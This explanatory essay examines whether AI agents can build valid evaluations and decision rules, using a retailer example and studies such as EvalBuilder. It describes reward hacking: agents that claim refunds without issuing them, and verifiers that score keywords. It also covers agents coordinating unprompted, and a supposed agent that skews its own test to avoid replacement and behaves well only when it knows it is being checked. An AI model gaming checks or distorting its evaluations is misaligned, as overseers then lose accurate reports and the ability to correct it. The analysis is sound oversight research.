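# Whether AI systems can build their own evaluation and decision systems, and what follows for governance

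## What an AI system would have to build

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps towards a given goal, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and do some research tasks. Companies test these agents before relying on them. At first, people wrote the tests, graded the answers and decided what to do about the results. Agents now do some of that work. They write tests, grade other models, assign tasks to one another and help decide which version of a model a developer keeps.

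An evaluation system is everything a developer needs to measure an AI system: tasks, software to run them, a way to score the answers, records, and a rule for interpreting the results. A decision system is the set of roles, rules and thresholds that turns those results into actions, such as keeping a version, assigning work or releasing a model.

One example can illustrate both evaluation and decision systems. A retailer uses version A of a customer-service agent every day. An engineer has built version B, and the retailer has to choose between them.

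### Inside one evaluation

The retailer starts with tasks. A task is a single test with fixed inputs and a definition of success. One task might involve an angry customer who wants her money back for a broken kettle. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, works through nearly the same case. The agent has to verify the customer's identity, refund no more than $100 and send a confirmation. A careful task also contains material that the tested agent never sees. In *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing systems), each task has a prompt written by a person, input files and a fixed list of tools. It also has a reference solution, the correct values that follow from it and a scoring program, all of which the designers hide from the agent.

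The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and runs it on tasks. At the retailer, it would give each version a fresh copy of the order database, have a second language model play the customer, and wipe everything before the next attempt. How the harness is built can decide the result. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a software vendor's write-up of an Anthropic engineer's experience, describes a newer model that looked better than it was because it tended to limit its database queries, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. When the engineer fixed the defect, much of the improvement disappeared.

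A verifier, which is a program or model, then has to score the answers. It can only use the evidence an attempt leaves behind, such as the agent's messages and the state of the database before and after. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Veritas* that an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it, so they instruct the system that writes their verifiers to trust the database over the messages. They also note that an agent handling a refund should get confirmation first and report back afterwards, even though the task text doesn't mention either step. Those rules are in company policy, and whoever writes the verifier has to know to look there.

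Code can check a database, but it is much worse at checking whether the agent explained the refund clearly. For that, the retailer would probably use a model judge, a language model that acts as the verifier and works from a written rubric. Model judges are cheap and flexible, but they introduce their own errors. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) reports that they favour the first of two answers, longer answers, and answers from their own model family. The last bias is hard to avoid in practice. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of how well coding agents build other agents, the judge came from the same model family as at least one of the builders whose work it graded. A stricter rubric is a partial remedy. For each criterion, the rubrics in *Verify by Doing* (2026) give the observations needed to check it, the evidence that would count against it, and a rule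 for cases that the evidence doesn't settle.

Anyone who later doubts a score will need the records. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript (the full log of an attempt) from the outcome (the state of the world afterwards). *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems*, a practitioner's essay on evaluation software, recommends that the log for each step include the version of the model and harness, the tool used, the cost, the change the step produced and the verifier's result. Without all of this, other people will struggle to replay or audit the run.

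Somebody also has to write the rule for scoring the results, and that rule can change which version wins even when the tasks and answers stay the same. Suppose version A has a 75% chance of succeeding on each attempt at any request, while version B always succeeds on 70% of requests and always fails on the rest. On average score, A wins, 75% to 70%. If the retailer instead runs each request three times and counts only those where all three attempts succeed, A falls to about 42% (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75) and B stays at 70%. If one success in three attempts is enough, A rises to 98%. Anthropic recommends the all-attempts rule where users need consistency, as customers do.

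Developers usually run an evaluation many times while improving an agent, which favors versions that exploit flaws in the verifier. Raising a score without doing what the score is meant to measure is called reward hacking. For example, an agent that writes "refund issued" without issuing a refund would pass a verifier that checks only messages. Zhang and colleagues cite a more drastic case, in which an exploit that solved no task scored 100% on three well-known benchmarks for coding agents. The official verifiers ran their tests in an environment that the agent or its code could modify, and accepted whatever results came out.

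### From a score to a decision

Somebody at the retailer has to act on a score before it changes anything. The engineer proposes version B, a colleague checks the test, and the head of customer service decides. They follow a rule, perhaps that B replaces A if it resolves at least five more requests in every hundred and never refunds more than policy allows. GitLab's *How to design a decision-grade pilot for agentic AI* advises companies to settle such a rule before they test anything. In its example, an agent must cut the effort of repairing failed software builds by at least 25%. The advice is sound even though it comes from a vendor, because a team that sees the scores first can choose a threshold that its preferred version meets.

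*Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* makes the same distinction in engineering terms. One part of the infrastructure runs the agent and records what happened. Another part chooses what to run and decides whether the result should lead to a release, a rollback or more training. El Filali and Bedar add that the decision about how much autonomy to grant the agent also depends on evaluation results. Whoever controls the evaluation therefore has some control over the agent's autonomy.

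AI agents can also be decision-makers. *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed teams of humans and agents that may decide by vote, debate, consensus or human approval.

### Five steps of handing over

Engineers have long ranked automation by how much control the human keeps. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea work to the levels of driving automation for cars. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) rank agents by the user's role, which moves from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. These scales rank control over the work itself, but the same idea applies to control over judging the work, which humans hand over in five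 steps.

| Step | What the AI system does | Who can still object |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs a test that people wrote | The authors of the test, the people who grade the answers, and the manager who decides |
| 2 | Grades the answers | Anyone who regrades a sample by hand, and the manager |
| 3 | Writes the tasks and the verifier | Whoever set the aim of the test and can compare it with a trusted one, and the manager |
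| 4 | Chooses what to measure | The manager, who can reject the result but has no agreed aim to hold it against |
| 5 | Sets the threshold and acts on the result | Anyone with the power to halt or reverse the action, usually afterwards |

*EvalBuilder* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts agents at step three. The agent writes the tasks and the verifier, tries them on a few models, and may revise both for up to 16 hours. The researchers set the target by supplying the scores those models earned on an expensive benchmark. The agent has to build a proxy benchmark, meaning a cheaper test that ranks the models in the same order. The researchers also fix the formula for comparing the two rankings and reserve some models, which the agent cannot query during construction, for the final check. This lets a person object to the proxy without reading the verifier, because they can see whether it ranks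 the models differently from the expensive benchmark.

At step four that comparison is no longer available. If an agent at the retailer decides to measure how fast each version closes a ticket, version B wins easily because it refunds everybody. The tasks may be realistic and the verifier free of bugs, so the head of customer service can object only if she has her own view of what good service is and insists on it.

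To reach step five, an AI system must write the decision rule as well as apply it automatically. Zhang and colleagues improved their verifier-writing system in a loop that kept an edit only if the resulting verifiers agreed better with official verdicts on a reserved set of tasks. It kept four edits in 32 rounds. A script could apply that rule without supervision, but the researchers had written the rule. At step five, the human becomes what Feng and colleagues call an observer, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* summarizes as a user who can only monitor.

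Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. The retailer could have a model that is able to work at step five and still restrict it to step two. An experiment on what agents can build is therefore weak evidence of how much work companies have handed over to them. The amount handed over is also weak evidence of capability, since a company can give its model a job that the model does badly.

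### Three claims inside one

"An agent built our evaluation" may mean that the code runs and returns a number for each version. It may mean that the evaluation is valid, so that the number reflects what the retailer cares about. Or it may mean that the retailer uses the evaluation without human review and switches to a new version because it scored higher. People often shift between these claims, usually from the easiest to establish to the hardest.

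An evaluation can run for a long time without being valid. The CORE-Bench benchmark ran without crashing, but it first gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a badly misleading score of 42%. A researcher at the company then found a verifier that rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…, along with ambiguous instructions and tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. The two changes were made together, so the scores don't show how much of the increase came from each.

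People also write tests with flaws like these. Zhang and colleagues describe how 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. A later audit found that 26 of the 500 tasks selected after this screening still had tests that accepted wrong answers. A machine-built evaluation should be judged against the human-built one a company would otherwise use, which is not a very high standard.

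Whether an organisation reviews an evaluation's results before acting on them depends on how careful the organisation is, not on how good the evaluation is. A careless retailer can act on a worthless evaluation, and a more careful retailer can keep reading transcripts even when its evaluation is excellent.

### Asked and unasked

The phrase "for themselves" also has two senses when we say that AI systems might build such things for themselves. An agent may build them at a person's request, as when the engineer tells it to write two hundred refund tasks for the next version. Anthropic's use of a model to repair its own tests is another example. An agent may also build them without being asked. For example, an agent told only to clear the queue of complaints might set up a scheme for scoring the other agents and send the difficult customers to whichever scores best. In July 2026, agents under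 test at OpenAI coordinated in ways that, according to War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, no human operator seems to have specified in advance.

Hasan and colleagues distinguish four kinds of authority: to carry out a task, to divide it up, to start new tasks "without an external trigger", and to change who works with whom and under what constraints. On their scale, an agent at the second-highest level may start sub-tasks within its assigned work, but only an agent at the highest level may rearrange the team.

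The line between building a test on request and building one unprompted is still blurry. An agent told to improve version B may well write a few tests to check its work, which are part of the job even though nobody mentioned them. The request may also come from another agent, since Feng and colleagues count AI systems among an agent's possible users. In that case, the agent builds a test on request, but no person has asked for it. Oversight depends on whether the chain of requests leads back to a person who knows that the test exists.

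### What rests on the answer

A retailer that chooses a bad customer-service agent loses some money. Developers of the most capable models also rely on evaluations when they decide whether to train, release or stop a model. Anthropic's policy, which El Filali and Bedar quote, describes these evaluations as tests designed to give "early warning" of dangerous capabilities. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, so there would be no trusted test of that risk to compare an AI-built one against.

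Several kinds of evidence bear on how far agents can build these systems, and all of them are limited. Theoretical arguments can show how a self-made evaluation goes wrong under stated assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold. Controlled experiments can show whether an agent's evaluation agrees with a trusted one, but only in subjects where a trusted one exists. Developers' own reports are often the only source of information about daily practice at the companies, and outsiders can rarely check them. METR (2026), an organisation that tests models independently of their developers, reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and concluded that the company's survey on model use gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. An investigated incident such as the one of July 2026 can prove that agents sometimes organise themselves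 without being asked, but a single case can't establish how often this happens.

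## Why an evaluation made by the evaluated system can mislead

Suppose the engineer at the retailer asks version B to write the refund tasks and the verifier for its own comparison with version A. The code runs, and B wins. That result can be wrong even if B did nothing dishonest. The test may measure something other than good service. B may be the luckiest of many versions the engineer tried. It may have left out the situations it handles badly. And the only checker of the test may be another copy of the same model.

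### A repeatable score can measure the wrong thing

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI because they cannot observe anxiety or intelligence directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) calls such an unobserved attribute a construct. A test has construct validity to the extent that evidence supports reading its scores as a measure of that attribute. Reliability is a weaker property because it only requires a test to give about the same score each time. B's test could meet that requirement by returning 92% every Monday, even if it measured only politeness.

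In an invented case from Cronbach and Meehl, scores on a test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities move together perfectly, and 0 means no linear relation.) That correlation is enough if an examiner only wants to predict sweating, but not if she claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, because ambitious students would sweat too. To support that claim, she needs X to rise with other signs of anxiety, such as ratings of tenseness by people who know the students, and to be unrelated to things like vocational aims, which would point to ambition. Researchers now call these requirements convergent and discriminant validity, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies both to AI benchmarks. At the retailer, B's test should rank versions in roughly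 the same order as later complaints do, and it should not rank them by the length of their messages.

*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) treats validity as a property of a score's interpretation, not of the test itself. The same refund test might be good evidence that B follows company policy but poor evidence that customers leave satisfied. Messick names two threats to validity and finds both in every assessment. A test can omit important parts of what it is meant to measure, or it can let irrelevant things affect the score. Some irrelevant things make the test harder than it should be, as when CORE-Bench's verifier rejected a correctly rounded number. Others make it easier, as in Messick's example of a reading test whose passage some examinees already know well. A self-made test is especially prone to being too easy in this way, because B will tend to write tasks about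 situations it knows, in words it would use itself.

Some machine-built evaluations fail more crudely. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) did not count an evaluation as successful if it ran but returned only constant or all-zero scores, or if it used the tested agent's predictions as the correct answers, which gives the same score however the agent behaves. Coding agents in their study often planned a thoughtful rubric but then wrote code that counted keywords. All of these evaluations would easily pass a reliability test.

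### Picking the winner

Even a valid score contains some error, so choosing the highest of many scores selects for error as well as quality. Suppose, for illustration, that the true quality of the retailer's candidate versions follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and that each score equals true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. The engineer tries 100 versions and keeps the one with the highest score.

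The variances of quality and error add, so the scores have variance 2 and standard deviation 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 2.51 × 1.41, or 3.5. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average half of the winner's lead comes from error, and its true quality is about 1.8.

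| Versions tried | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

As the engineer tries more versions, the winner gets better, but its score overstates how good it is by a larger amount. This overstatement is easy to correct if the errors are independent. A fresh test of the winner would give about 1.8 on average.

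Running the same test again won't help if the error comes from a fixed flaw in the verifier rather than chance, because the winner will score 3.5 again. A held-out test (one kept from the builder and used only for the final check) exposes the gap only if its flaws are different, which is hard to count on when the same model writes both tests.

This is one form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El Filali and Bedar apply the law to AI benchmarks, including a test in which a model must find a single fact planted in a very long text. They write that pursuing high scores on this test has led models to pay too much attention to irrelevant details, which may make them worse at summarising.

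Selecting from more versions can make the result worse when some versions can exploit the verifier. Suppose that in the illustration each version also has a 1% chance of triggering a defect that adds 10 points to its score and nothing to its quality. The highest-scoring of 10 versions then has an average true quality of about 1.0, but the highest-scoring of 100 has only about 0.8. With 100 versions, there is a 63% chance that at least one triggers the defect, and a version that does will almost always get the highest score, however bad it is.

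### Two checkers with the same blind spot

The retailer could add a second checker to catch what the first one misses. This helps less the more often both miss the same faults. Suppose each checker overlooks 20% of the faults in a test. If their errors are independent, both overlook a given fault 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If their errors correlate at 0.5, both overlook it 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12% of the time, three times as often. A copy that makes exactly the same errors as the first checker would catch none of the faults the first one missed.

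An error correlation of 0.5 is realistic for current models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on picking the better of two answers on 400 questions with trusted labels. The three models come from different companies and were right 91% to 93% of the time, yet their errors correlated at 0.56. The errors of ten judges built from five smaller models correlated at only about 0.2, although these judges were wrong much more often. The paper could not establish why the stronger models shared more of their errors.

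*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency among older models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, versus the third expected from random guessing. In forecasting too, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

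Adding more checkers does little about this. If n judges have an average error correlation of r, they carry roughly as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, which made the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, no panel would be equivalent to more than 2.6. All nine models were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 questions, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, but people often disagree on these questions, so some of the shared errors may be defensible minority readings.

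That objection is weaker when the questions have clearer right answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

These studies compare different models, whereas a model that tests its own work is closer to the copy in the illustration. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) examined 249 runs in which an agent submitted wrong code for an engineering simulation after doing its own checks. In 28.5% of these runs, the agent's tests contained the same error as its code. In 73.1%, the tests covered too few situations, and in 70.3%, they used generic consistency checks that wrong code could pass. These are shares of failed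 runs only, so they don't show how often self-testing fails overall. They suggest that weak tests are a bigger problem than tests that share the code's misconceptions, at least in this kind of work.

Models miss some of their own errors because of the conversation they are in, even when they know enough to catch them. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often correct an error presented as someone else's but leave the same error in their own output. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) therefore proposes reviewing output in a separate session. Hamdi and colleagues tried something similar by giving coding and testing to separate agents. In their trial, which they call exploratory, the estimated chance of three successes in a row was 88.8%, compared with 78.8% for the best single-agent setup. But a fresh session can't supply knowledge the model lacks, so if B has never learned that company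 policy treats gift cards differently, a second copy of B won't know it either.

The retailer could use a different model as the checker, but there is a trade-off between independence and accuracy. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of smaller ones that anybody can download. However, the smaller models were right only about two thirds of the time, and a mixed panel did slightly worse by majority vote than the three leading models alone (91.5% against 93.3%). An outside reviewer can also introduce errors of its own. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), about 9% of the false alarms raised by reviewers from another model family seemed to come from the reviewer's own training, mostly cases where it flagged a real feature or tool as non-existent. That figure is rough because the classification relied on unvalidated keywords.

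The choice of judge can also bias a comparison between versions. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for others, the judge overrated models weaker than itself and underrated stronger ones. It marked a correct answer as wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. If the retailer used version A to grade version B, A would tend to penalise B on the requests where B had improved.

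### Who checks the checker

Every remedy so far adds another evaluator, which must also be evaluated. El Filali and Bedar call the use of models to judge models a "recursive dependency". Cronbach and Meehl describe the same problem in psychology, where an examiner who keeps looking for a more fundamental standard ends up in "infinite frustration".

Zhou and colleagues needed three levels of evaluation. Agents wrote the evaluations, another agent compared them in pairs, and three human experts compared 40 of the same pairs to check that agent's verdicts. The agent picked the same overall winner as the human majority in 39 of the 40 pairs, but on the narrower question of which plan was better, it matched them only half the time. The checks ended with the human experts, who agreed closely with one another.

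In mathematics and some software, the checking can stop at a formal proof. A small, well-understood program can check such a proof step by step, no matter who wrote it. If B proves that its code can never refund more than $100, nobody needs to trust B. The proof doesn't show that $100 is the right limit, or that the formal statement matches the company's intended policy.

Anything short of a full proof gives much less assurance. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes the use of AI agents in economic theory, warns that a claim is not certified just because a verifier failed to find a flaw in it. If the model that proposes a claim and the model that checks it both accept a false step, the error would go undetected. Even simple programs need checking, since *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) reports that rule-based checkers of mathematical answers wrongly rejected up to half of the answers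 equivalent to the correct one in some formats.

Checking can also stop at physical outcomes, such as whether a refund reached the customer's account, because no model's opinion changes them. But outcomes arrive late, and nobody wants to wait for the most dangerous failures to happen. Outcomes can also leave the important question unanswered, since a completed refund doesn't show that the company owed it.

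Held-out data is available sooner, provided that somebody other than the evaluated system chose and labelled it. It becomes less independent with reuse, because once the engineer has compared 100 versions on the same held-out tasks and kept the best, those tasks have become part of the selection. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to find out how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. However, Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that, when the judge is no more capable than the model it judges, no statistical correction can cut the amount of trusted data needed by more than half. An evaluation that would need 1,000 human-checked answers without the judge still needs at least 500 with it. A developer comparing its newest model with others has no better judge, so the limit applies where reliable evaluation matters most.

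Human judgement is slow and inconsistent, but it is hard to replace when the question is what the retailer wants from customer service. Somebody has to answer that, because neither a proof nor a bank statement can settle it.

Cronbach and Meehl didn't think the chain had to end in a perfect standard, and their example was the thermometer. People first judged heat by touch. The height of a mercury column agreed roughly with touch, different observers got similar readings, and the melting point of a given material came out nearly the same each time. Eventually a physical theory explained why mercury expands, and people came to trust the thermometer over the sense of touch they had first checked it against. An AI-built evaluation could gain authority in the same way, for instance by predicting complaints better than the head of customer service. But people accepted the thermometer because of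 evidence from outside it, such as the melting points. If B writes the test, takes it and confirms that it is sound, the retailer has no such outside evidence.

### What an imperfect check is still good for

The strongest objection to this argument is that checking work is often much easier than doing it. When it is, a model can reliably check work that it can't reliably do. Factoring 8,051 by hand takes a while, but confirming that it equals 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. Calming an angry customer may take twenty messages, but confirming her refund takes one database query.

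Developers can't infer from a model's skill at a job that it can write good tests for that job. Hamdi and colleagues had 15 models write simulation code and, separately, tests for such code. A test succeeded only if it accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones that the researchers had prepared. The best programmer produced correct code in 87.1% of attempts, but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded. The best test-writer succeeded with 82.6% of its tests. These results don't prove that testing is harder than coding, because the two tasks have different success criteria.

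An unreliable check can still lead to better work. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that solve problems by typing commands into a computer. They scored each agent's first complete solution with the official verifier and compared the result with the agent's own conclusion. The agents caught only 61% of their wrong solutions and repaired about half of those. Even so, accuracy rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one. The study had no comparison group that kept working without checking, so the checks may not account for all of that gain. But the agents that were best at repairing the errors they caught also had the highest final accuracy, which suggests that the checks mattered.

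When an agent concluded that its solution was wrong, it was right 93% of the time, but when it found no error, the solution was correct only 52% of the time. Part of the reason is that so many first solutions were wrong. If 90% of them had been correct and the agents had checked equally well, about 95% of the solutions in which they found no error would have been correct (this is again an illustration, not a finding). A self-check that finds no error therefore looks more trustworthy as the agent's solutions improve, even if its checking gets no better. The retailer could sensibly let B check its replies before sending them without treating B's approval of itself as a reason to release B.

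The flaws in SWE-bench's human-written tests are not unusual. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity. The case for human-built tests is therefore that a person's oversights are less likely to coincide with the weaknesses of the model under test, not that people write better tests.

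### Mistakes, exploits and deliberate distortion

An inflated score on a self-made test can have quite different causes, and a remedy that works for one may be useless against another.

B may have left out tasks about gift cards by mistake, perhaps because it had no information showing that they matter. In that case, the engineer can point out the gap and B will add the tasks. Broader tasks, a dissimilar second checker and a trusted sample also help, because nothing in the process counteracts them.

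Reward hacking comes from selecting for high scores. If the verifier accepts the message "refund issued" as proof of payment and the engineer keeps whichever version scores highest, versions that write the message without paying will spread, even if none has anything like a plan to cheat. Adding more tasks with the same verifier only gives these versions more chances to score. The engineer has to repair the verifier, keep it where the agent can't alter it, and check the best results against another source, such as the bank records. She should also expect further selection to favor versions that exploit another defect.

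Deliberate distortion would mean that B builds the test to bring about a particular decision. For example, B might leave out gift cards because it handles them badly and a poor score would lead the retailer to replace it. The omission would look the same as the honest mistake, but asking B to review the test would be pointless, and B might behave well on any check that it recognised as one. The engineer would have to stop B from choosing the tasks, keep the held-out tasks secret from it and store the logs where it can't edit them. None of the studies above tested for deliberate distortion, and Cotra's warning about the lack of settled methods applies to it too.

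The direction of the errors is a partial clue to their cause. Honest mistakes sometimes lower the builder's own score, whereas exploits and distortion normally raise it. But a shared blind spot is an honest mistake that also raises the score, so errors that all favor the builder are weak evidence of intent. If the engineer can't identify the cause, having somebody else choose the tasks gives some protection against all of them, though it takes up much of the time she hoped to save by asking B.

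## Experiments in which agents build evaluations

Researchers can test whether an agent can build a valid test by having it imitate one that people already use. Zhu and colleagues did this in EvalBuilder, and their agents' proxy benchmarks ranked models only slightly better than chance. In other studies, agents did much better at narrower jobs, such as finding mistakes in benchmarks that people had written.

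### Fifty tasks to rank ten models

EvalBuilder has two target benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (the 500 tasks selected after SWE-bench was screened) and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks that agents solve by typing commands). Five models served as builders: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each built one proxy for each target, for ten runs in total. A proxy needed about 50 new tasks, and builders had instructions not to copy or lightly reword the originals.

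The proxies had to rank ten models. The builder received the target scores and records of attempts for seven of them, and could try draft tasks on those seven. After each round of changes, a fixed program reported how closely the proxy matched the seven known scores. The builder had no access to the other three models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6). Once the builder submitted its proxy, the researchers' software ran all ten models on the tasks and graded the new answers with the builder's verifier, so a builder couldn't succeed by inventing answers or keeping only the convenient ones. Only one run used the full 16 hours, and the shortest ended after about four and a half.

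The main measure is pairwise accuracy, which is the share of model pairs that the proxy puts in the same order as the target benchmark, counting only pairs whose target scores differ. Suppose three models score 80%, 70% and 60% on the target, and 55%, 60% and 40% on the proxy. The proxy correctly ranks the third model below the other two but reverses the first two, so its pairwise accuracy is 2/3. A random ranking gets half the pairs right on average. A tie on the proxy counts as a mistake.

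The best proxy for Terminal-Bench, built by Claude Opus 4.7, correctly ordered 31 of the 45 possible pairs of the ten models, a pairwise accuracy of 0.689. On SWE-bench Verified, excluding three pairs with equal target scores left 42, and GPT-5.4's proxy did best by ordering 26 of them correctly. Average pairwise accuracy over all ten runs was about 0.53, and five of the ten proxies scored below 0.5.

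Even the best result could be luck. A random ranking of ten models orders at least 31 of 45 pairs correctly about 8% of the time, and at least one of five random rankings does so about a third of the time. The rank correlations are slightly better evidence of skill. Claude Opus 4.7's proxies had the highest rank correlation with the target on both benchmarks, at 0.47 and 0.59.

The job is also hard because even a valid test of 50 tasks is noisy. If one model can solve 80% of some kind of task and another can solve 75%, and their results on each task are independent, a test of 50 such tasks will put them in the wrong order roughly a quarter of the time. Zhu and colleagues didn't have people build proxies under the same conditions, and they didn't report how well 50 tasks drawn at random from the target would have done. Their results show that these proxies can't replace the expensive benchmarks,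 but not that a human team with 16 hours would have done better.

### Scores that fell with fresh answers

The proxies looked much better during construction than in the final check. Zhu and colleagues report pairwise accuracy at both stages for some runs. During construction, the builder was scoring answers it had collected itself.

| Builder and target | Visible models, builder's collected answers | Visible models, fresh answers | Pairs with a held-out model, fresh answers |
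|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, SWE-bench Verified | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.33 |

The first row, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the builder, has the clearest history. The builder found that most of its programming tasks were so easy that every visible model got full marks. It wrote a larger pool and picked nine tasks whose results happened to agree with the known scores. The software rejected this version because a proxy needed at least 40 tasks, so the builder added 31 on which, by its own account, all the visible models scored the same. These made the test long enough without affecting the ranking. In the next round, the builder identified the narrow core as a weakness and tried broader sets, but agreement with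 the known scores fell, so it kept the nine. When the same seven models answered the final tasks again, pairwise accuracy among them dropped from 0.90 to 0.55.

This is the same problem the retailer had in picking a winner from 100 versions. A builder that searches through enough tasks will find some that match seven known scores by chance. In the last row of the table, though, the result improved. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proxy for Terminal-Bench ordered 6 of 21 visible pairs correctly during construction and 12 of 21 with fresh answers, although the saved tasks and verifier hadn't changed between its last two rounds. A measure that can double like that is very noisy, so some of the falls in the other rows may be noise too.

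The held-out models exposed a different weakness. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's proxy for SWE-bench Verified kept a pairwise accuracy of 0.70 on visible pairs with fresh answers (14 of 20), but it correctly ordered only 3 of the 22 pairs that included a held-out model, or 0.14. Such a gap is a sign of overfitting, where a method fits the cases used to build it but fails on new ones. Accuracy on the 22 pairs is so far below chance partly because they aren't independent. Nineteen of them compare one of the three held-out models with a visible one, so a proxy that puts those three models at the wrong end of the ranking will get nearly all of these pairs wrong.

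Claude Opus 4.7's proxy for SWE-bench Verified did better on held-out pairs (0.68) than on visible ones (0.50), but the way its verifier worked is a reason to doubt that this shows good generalization. The verifier stored a model judge's earlier verdicts by task and model name, and used them to take points off some answers that passed its automatic checks, without checking whether the judge had seen those same answers. It had no stored verdicts for the held-out models, so only the visible models could lose points this way. If the held-out models really were stronger, this would have helped the proxy rank them above the visible ones for a reason unrelated to the quality of their answers. The proxy also gave all three held-out models the same score, so it couldn't tell them apart.

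### Verifiers that ignored the answers

On six of the ten proxies, the differences between models were less than half as large as on the target benchmark. In GPT-5.4's proxy for Terminal-Bench, the standard deviation of scores was about 6% of the original. Two models that differ by 20 points on Terminal-Bench would differ by about one point on such a proxy. In a set of fifty tasks, each task is worth two points, so one unlucky answer can reverse the models' order.

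The verifier helps explain the compression. It had only six branches with grading rules, and any non-empty answer to a task outside them scored 0.1. One such task was to write a program that merges overlapping intervals. It had clear instructions and a sensible reference answer, but the verifier never used the answer, and all ten models scored 0.1. Another, a code review, failed in the same way. Zhu and colleagues note that more varied tasks don't help if nothing connects them to the score.

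A verifier's score can also depend on the answer and still measure very little. GPT-5.4 built a verifier for SWE-bench Verified that looked for keywords, signs of code and tests, and a suitable length. The researchers tested it with fake answers made of each task's keywords, a function that did nothing, some words about testing and irrelevant padding, and these answers got high scores. GPT-5.4 had also tuned the penalties for long answers until the ranking of its saved answers improved, then rescaled the scores to match the average and spread of the target scores. The rescaling made the proxy look well calibrated but added no information about the models.

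Plausible scores are a poor guide for the same reason. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proxy for SWE-bench Verified produced the scores closest to the target, with an average error of three percentage points, but it ordered only 18 of 42 pairs correctly. A company that checked whether the numbers looked about right would have chosen this proxy over all the others.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that skill at building benchmarks is closely related to skill at coding and research. Their evidence is thin, because they did only ten runs and tried each combination of builder and target once. Claude Opus 4.7, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were also both builders and candidates, so when Claude Opus 4.7 built a proxy, it was one of the hidden models. In a GPT-5.4 run, the model that answered under the name Kimi 2.5 was Kimi K2.6, which should have been hidden. Newer models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5,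 which Hossain and colleagues tested as judges, might build better benchmarks.

### Careful plans and keyword counts

A company testing its own agent rarely has an expensive benchmark to imitate. It has the agent's code, logs of past runs and perhaps a sentence about what matters. Zhou and colleagues at AWS, Amazon's cloud company, studied this situation with 20 agents, including a hotel finder, a trip planner and a tool that extracts diagnoses from medical documents. They requested two evaluations of each agent. One request just asked for an evaluation, and the other named a goal, such as checking how well the hotel results matched the requested place and dates.

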